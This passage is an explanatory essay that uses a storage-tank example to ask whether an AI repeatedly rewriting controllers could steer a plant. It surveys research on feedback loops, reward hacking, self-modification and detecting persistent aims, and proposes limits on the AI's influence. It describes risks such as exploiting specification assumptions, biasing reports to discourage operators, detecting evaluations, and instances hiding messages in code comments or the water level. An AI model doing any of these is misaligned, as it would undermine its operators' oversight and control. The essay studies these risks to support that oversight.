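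## Whether repetition gives the AI influence over the plant

The owner could prevent the 12 pump starts a day by adding one line to the specification. The AI would still have a lot to decide, because almost any specification allows many controllers that behave differently. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) describes a method that produces a set of allowed commands for each state instead of a single command. Any controller that picks from these sets meets the requirement. For the tank, both on and off are allowed at every reading between 1.1 m and 8.95 m.

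### Two safe tanks

Suppose one controller starts the pump at 2.5 m and stops it at 2 m, and another starts it at 8 m and stops it at 7.5 m. Both have valid certificates for the range from 1 m to 9 m. In rainy weather, one keeps the water near 2 m and the other near 8 m. The two tanks are then in very different positions when something changes:

| Change | Tank near 2 m | Tank near 8 m |
|---|---|---|
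| The fire service asks for a 3 m reserve | Has to wait for rain | Already complies |
| The water authority lowers the upper limit to 7 m | Already complies | Needs up to two hours of pumping |
| A storm brings 1.2 m per hour | Overflows after more than 30 hours | Overflows after about 5 hours |

The choice also affects which controllers can come next, because the water level has to be inside a new controller's safe set at the handover. If the owner asks for a new controller whenever a storm threatens to fill the tank, an AI whose controllers keep the water near 8 m will also get more requests.

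An AI that wrote only one controller could have kept the tank near 8 m for years, so repetition doesn't create this kind of influence. But repetition does let the AI respond to things the controller never measures. The pump's program reads only the water level, while the AI that rewrites it every hour may also read the owner's complaints or a letter from the fire service about a possible reserve. It could then empty the tank before the formal request arrives.

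AI systems differ in how they use such freedom. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) studied language-model agents that repeatedly improve a program while the safety rules stay fixed. Agents with different values took different approaches to the same task, and agents told to value openness performed significantly differently from agents told to value conservation. People chose the values in these experiments, and an AI's own biases may be weaker or harder to notice.

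Engineers often ask synthesis software for a controller that gives certain guarantees as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. The specification requires nothing once an assumption fails, so a controller can satisfy it by making an assumption false, as *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) points out. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a forklift that sometimes stopped and never moved on for this reason. That controller had only 80 states, so the developers could trace the behaviour to the specification and correct it, but their later controllers were too large to inspect by hand. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) recommends that controllers also help their surroundings meet the assumptions where possible.

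### A loop through the world

An AI that learns from the plant's records learns partly from the effects of its own earlier controllers. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop. In the paper's example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank then refits its model to the new defaults, it is using data that its earlier predictions influenced.

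Suppose the tank's AI forecasts each day's inflow and schedules that much pumping. Farmers upstream can see the schedule, and they drain more water from their fields when the pump is going to run longer. If $\theta_t$ is the forecast for day $t$ in metres, the actual inflow is $1 + \varepsilon\theta_t$. One metre would arrive anyway, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the farmers respond. Each evening the AI adopts the day's inflow as its next forecast:

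$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \varepsilon\theta_t.$$

| Revision | Forecast with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Forecast with $\varepsilon = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 7 | 1.98 | 12.9 |

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the forecast settles at 2 m, because $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, and each revision halves the remaining distance. With $\varepsilon$ at 1.2, each increase is 1.2 times the last, so the forecast grows without limit. By the seventh revision the inflow has reached 12.9 m a day, above the world model's limit of 0.5 m per hour, or 12 m a day. Nobody wanted this growth, and every forecast was a reasonable response to the latest data.

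Perdomo and colleagues use the same equation to show that refitting can diverge. Their general condition for convergence uses three quantities:

- A change in the model's parameters shifts the distribution of the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of the change.
- The gradient of the loss, the penalty for errors, changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the parameters or the data.
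- The loss curves upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least $\gamma$.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, refitting converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For squared errors, as in the tank example, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon < 1$. Without the curvature condition, refitting can fail to converge no matter how weakly the data depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which the model jumps between −1 and 1 forever.

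The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. A tank violates this assumption because today's level depends on last week's pumping. *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) extends the idea to plants whose dynamics respond to the controller. If the plant is stable, a stable solution exists as long as these responses are small enough in total. If the plant is unstable, the paper's condition requires the early responses to be smaller than the later ones.

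The process can converge on an undesirable result. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the pump ends up moving twice as much water as it would if the farmers couldn't see the schedule. The forecast also ends up exactly right every day, so an owner who judges the AI by forecast accuracy would be very satisfied with it despite the extra pumping.

### Learners that change their own inputs

Refitting does not account for the loop, but some training methods lead a learner to exploit it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change the distribution of their own inputs. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better or by making its audience easier to predict. The training method may hide the incentive to change the audience, so that the learner never acts on it, but a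 different method may reveal it.

Krueger and colleagues built two tiny tasks to detect this. In one, the learner forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. In the other task, the learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. The learner was trained to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should never cooperate.

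Ordinary learners nearly always behaved as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, although they still scored points for the same things. Learners that happened to invest in the next round did better, so the outer loop copied them. Even without an outer loop, a common method called Q-learning failed the game in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so its cooperation was mostly followed by the reward for earlier cooperation.

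In a simulated news service, the outer loop produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also shifted readers' interests further and changed the mix of readers faster. The extra shift appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, so a test of less accurate ones would have missed it.

The remedy tested, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. It worked well in the two small tasks, although cooperation still reached 20 percent with ten learners and an outer-loop update at every step. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

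A tank owner could create an outer loop by accident. Suppose the owner runs several versions of the AI on similar tanks and each month copies the one with the lowest electricity bill. The AI's instructions may mention only the next hour, but the monthly choice favours versions that prepare the tank for later hours. This is welcome if the winning version pumps before a storm, but less so if it writes reports that discourage operators from asking for expensive changes. The experiments of Krueger and colleagues show that selection can have this effect, but they used very small learners and are little guide to how often it would happen with a frontier model.

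### Later tests on language models

A language model can enter such a loop without any retraining. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) showed in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that a model's outputs can change the world, which changes its later outputs. The model may then optimise an objective that nobody stated and cause harmful side effects. They report that neither better prompting nor larger models removed the problem. The hourly AI is in such a loop because each prompt contains readings that its last controller helped produce.

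Repeated training has amplified models' traits in some experiments but not others. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as flattery or superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100. When the models were trained on documents, this happened in only 12 of 270 trials. When they were trained on conversations, one trait grew stronger with 24 initial examples but faded with 26. Amplification was reliable only when each model continued from its predecessor's weights and was trained to prefer its predecessor's outputs. It mostly disappeared when every round restarted from the original model.

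*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias* (2026) found that repeated training on a model's own outputs does amplify preference bias, under both continual fine-tuning and standard retraining. It simulated human feedback in the loop, which may partly explain the difference. If so, starting from a fresh model may not be enough to prevent amplification when human feedback on one model shapes the next model's training data.

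*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) studied models that choose their own modifications. In 54 experiments with six models, none adopted values that favoured deception or harm, but the study measured stated values rather than behaviour. Whether a model stopped modifying itself depended more on which model it was than on its objective. GPT-4o made over 100 changes that produced versions a blind judge couldn't distinguish from the previous ones. An AI that changed the tank's controller in this way would cause many handovers with no benefit.

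None of these studies had a model control a physical plant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the reliability of models that influence their own data as an open question.

### Telling feedback from an aim

An AI pursues an aim across versions if it chooses today's controller to bring about a result several replacements later. Feedback can produce similar behaviour without any aim. For example, if the water returns to 8 m after every disturbance, the AI may be aiming for that level, but the forecast in the farmers' example also returns to 2 m by itself when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5.

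Measuring the AI's influence doesn't answer the question either. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures how much information an agent's choices carry about later states. If the AI picks the 2 m or the 8 m controller with equal probability, and the level a day later always shows which one it picked, its choice carries one bit of information about that level, even if it chose by tossing a coin.

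Better evidence would come from comparing the AI's choices with what the data alone support. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin that lands heads with a probability of 0.6 plus 0.2 times the forecast probability of heads. Refitting leads to a forecast of 0.75, which is exactly right. A forecaster that accounts for its own influence and minimises its expected squared error instead forecasts 0.833, although the true probability is then only 0.767. The exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, and expected squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. If the tank's AI kept forecasting more inflow than the records support, and this brought a benefit later, simple refitting couldn't explain it.

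Engineers could also block one route to see if the AI finds another. If they fix the switching points and the water still ends up near 8 m, because the AI now forecasts too little inflow and schedules less pumping, it becomes more plausible that the AI is aiming for that level. They could also use a version of the causal test of agency, changing only what will happen ten replacements from now and checking whether the AI writes a different controller today. An AI that prepares for next week's storm would pass this test too, so a pass is worrying only if the AI is working towards something that nobody asked for.

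Such experiments have to look like normal operation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. There is little evidence so far on whether AIs have aims that last across versions. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), no agent tried to persist beyond its session in any of the 18 runs, but the agents had no task and so had little reason to try.

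Bengio and colleagues propose to prevent such aims from forming by training a predictor without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. In their example, a point moves one step left or right along a number line, with odds that depend on the prediction. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically cannot guide the point to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still guide the point to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The paper sets out requirements and a safety argument but not a complete algorithm. A plant also needs something to choose actions, and the proposal leaves that to separate code with explicit rules.

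### Limits on influence and what they cost

People or fixed events can decide when the AI writes a controller. If the owner requests one only once a month and when equipment or requirements change, the AI might write 15 a year instead of 8,760. That gives it far fewer chances to steer the plant, though its earlier controllers may still affect how often the events occur. But the tank would miss most of the cheap electricity, and there might be nobody awake to request a new controller when a storm warning arrives at night.

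Withholding live measurements, as davidad's 2022 design did, breaks the loop that runs through the plant's records and keeps the AI from discovering sensor errors that it could exploit. But then the AI can't see that the pump is wearing out, and it has to write every controller for the whole range from 1 m to 9 m, even if the tank is at 5.3 m. The owner could instead release the readings after a month. The AI could then allow for wear, but not for anything that happened this week.

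A fixed rule can choose among verified controllers. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for such choices. The tank's owner could let software install whichever of the AI's controllers has the lowest simulated electricity cost. However, the AI could still influence the result by submitting only controllers that keep the water near 8 m. To prevent this, the software could simulate all 50,451 pairs of switching points that the engineers approved in advance. At a tenth of a second per simulation, this takes 84 minutes on one processor and 42 on two, so two processors are enough to finish within the hour. The AI then has no influence over the choice, but the tank gets no new kinds of controller, such as a day-ahead planner.

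The AI could also write a template of permitted commands and let the fixed rule choose among them. *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) finds that software can adapt such a template to an additional objective faster than it can build a new strategy. Using a template recovers some of the lost flexibility, but people still have to rewrite the rule whenever their priorities change.

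Using a fresh AI instance for each controller removes the memory that a long plan would normally need. The results of Roe and colleagues suggest that fresh starts also limit the growth of unwanted traits. But every instance of the same model has the same biases, and one instance can leave information for the next in the code's comments or even in the water level. Instances that all share an aim wouldn't need to leave messages to pursue it. Another drawback of fresh starts is that each instance has to relearn how this tank behaves and may repeat a mistake that the last one had already corrected.

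Specifications can also cover long-run behaviour. Suppose the owner requires the average level over each calendar week to stay between 4 m and 6 m. The AI can then no longer keep the tank near 2 m or 8 m. But a controller that takes over midweek has to account for the levels earlier that week. If the average is 7 m over the first five days, the last two must average no more than 3.5 m. After six days at 7 m, the last day would have to average 0 m, which no safe controller could do. Each certificate therefore also has to show that the next controller will still be able to meet the weekly requirement.

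Such a rule makes the tank less adaptable in unusual weeks. If the fire service wants the tank nearly full during a drought, the owner must first change the specification and an engineer must review the change. The rule also covers only the quantity someone included in it. An AI that has to keep the weekly average at 5 m can still choose which days the tank is almost empty.
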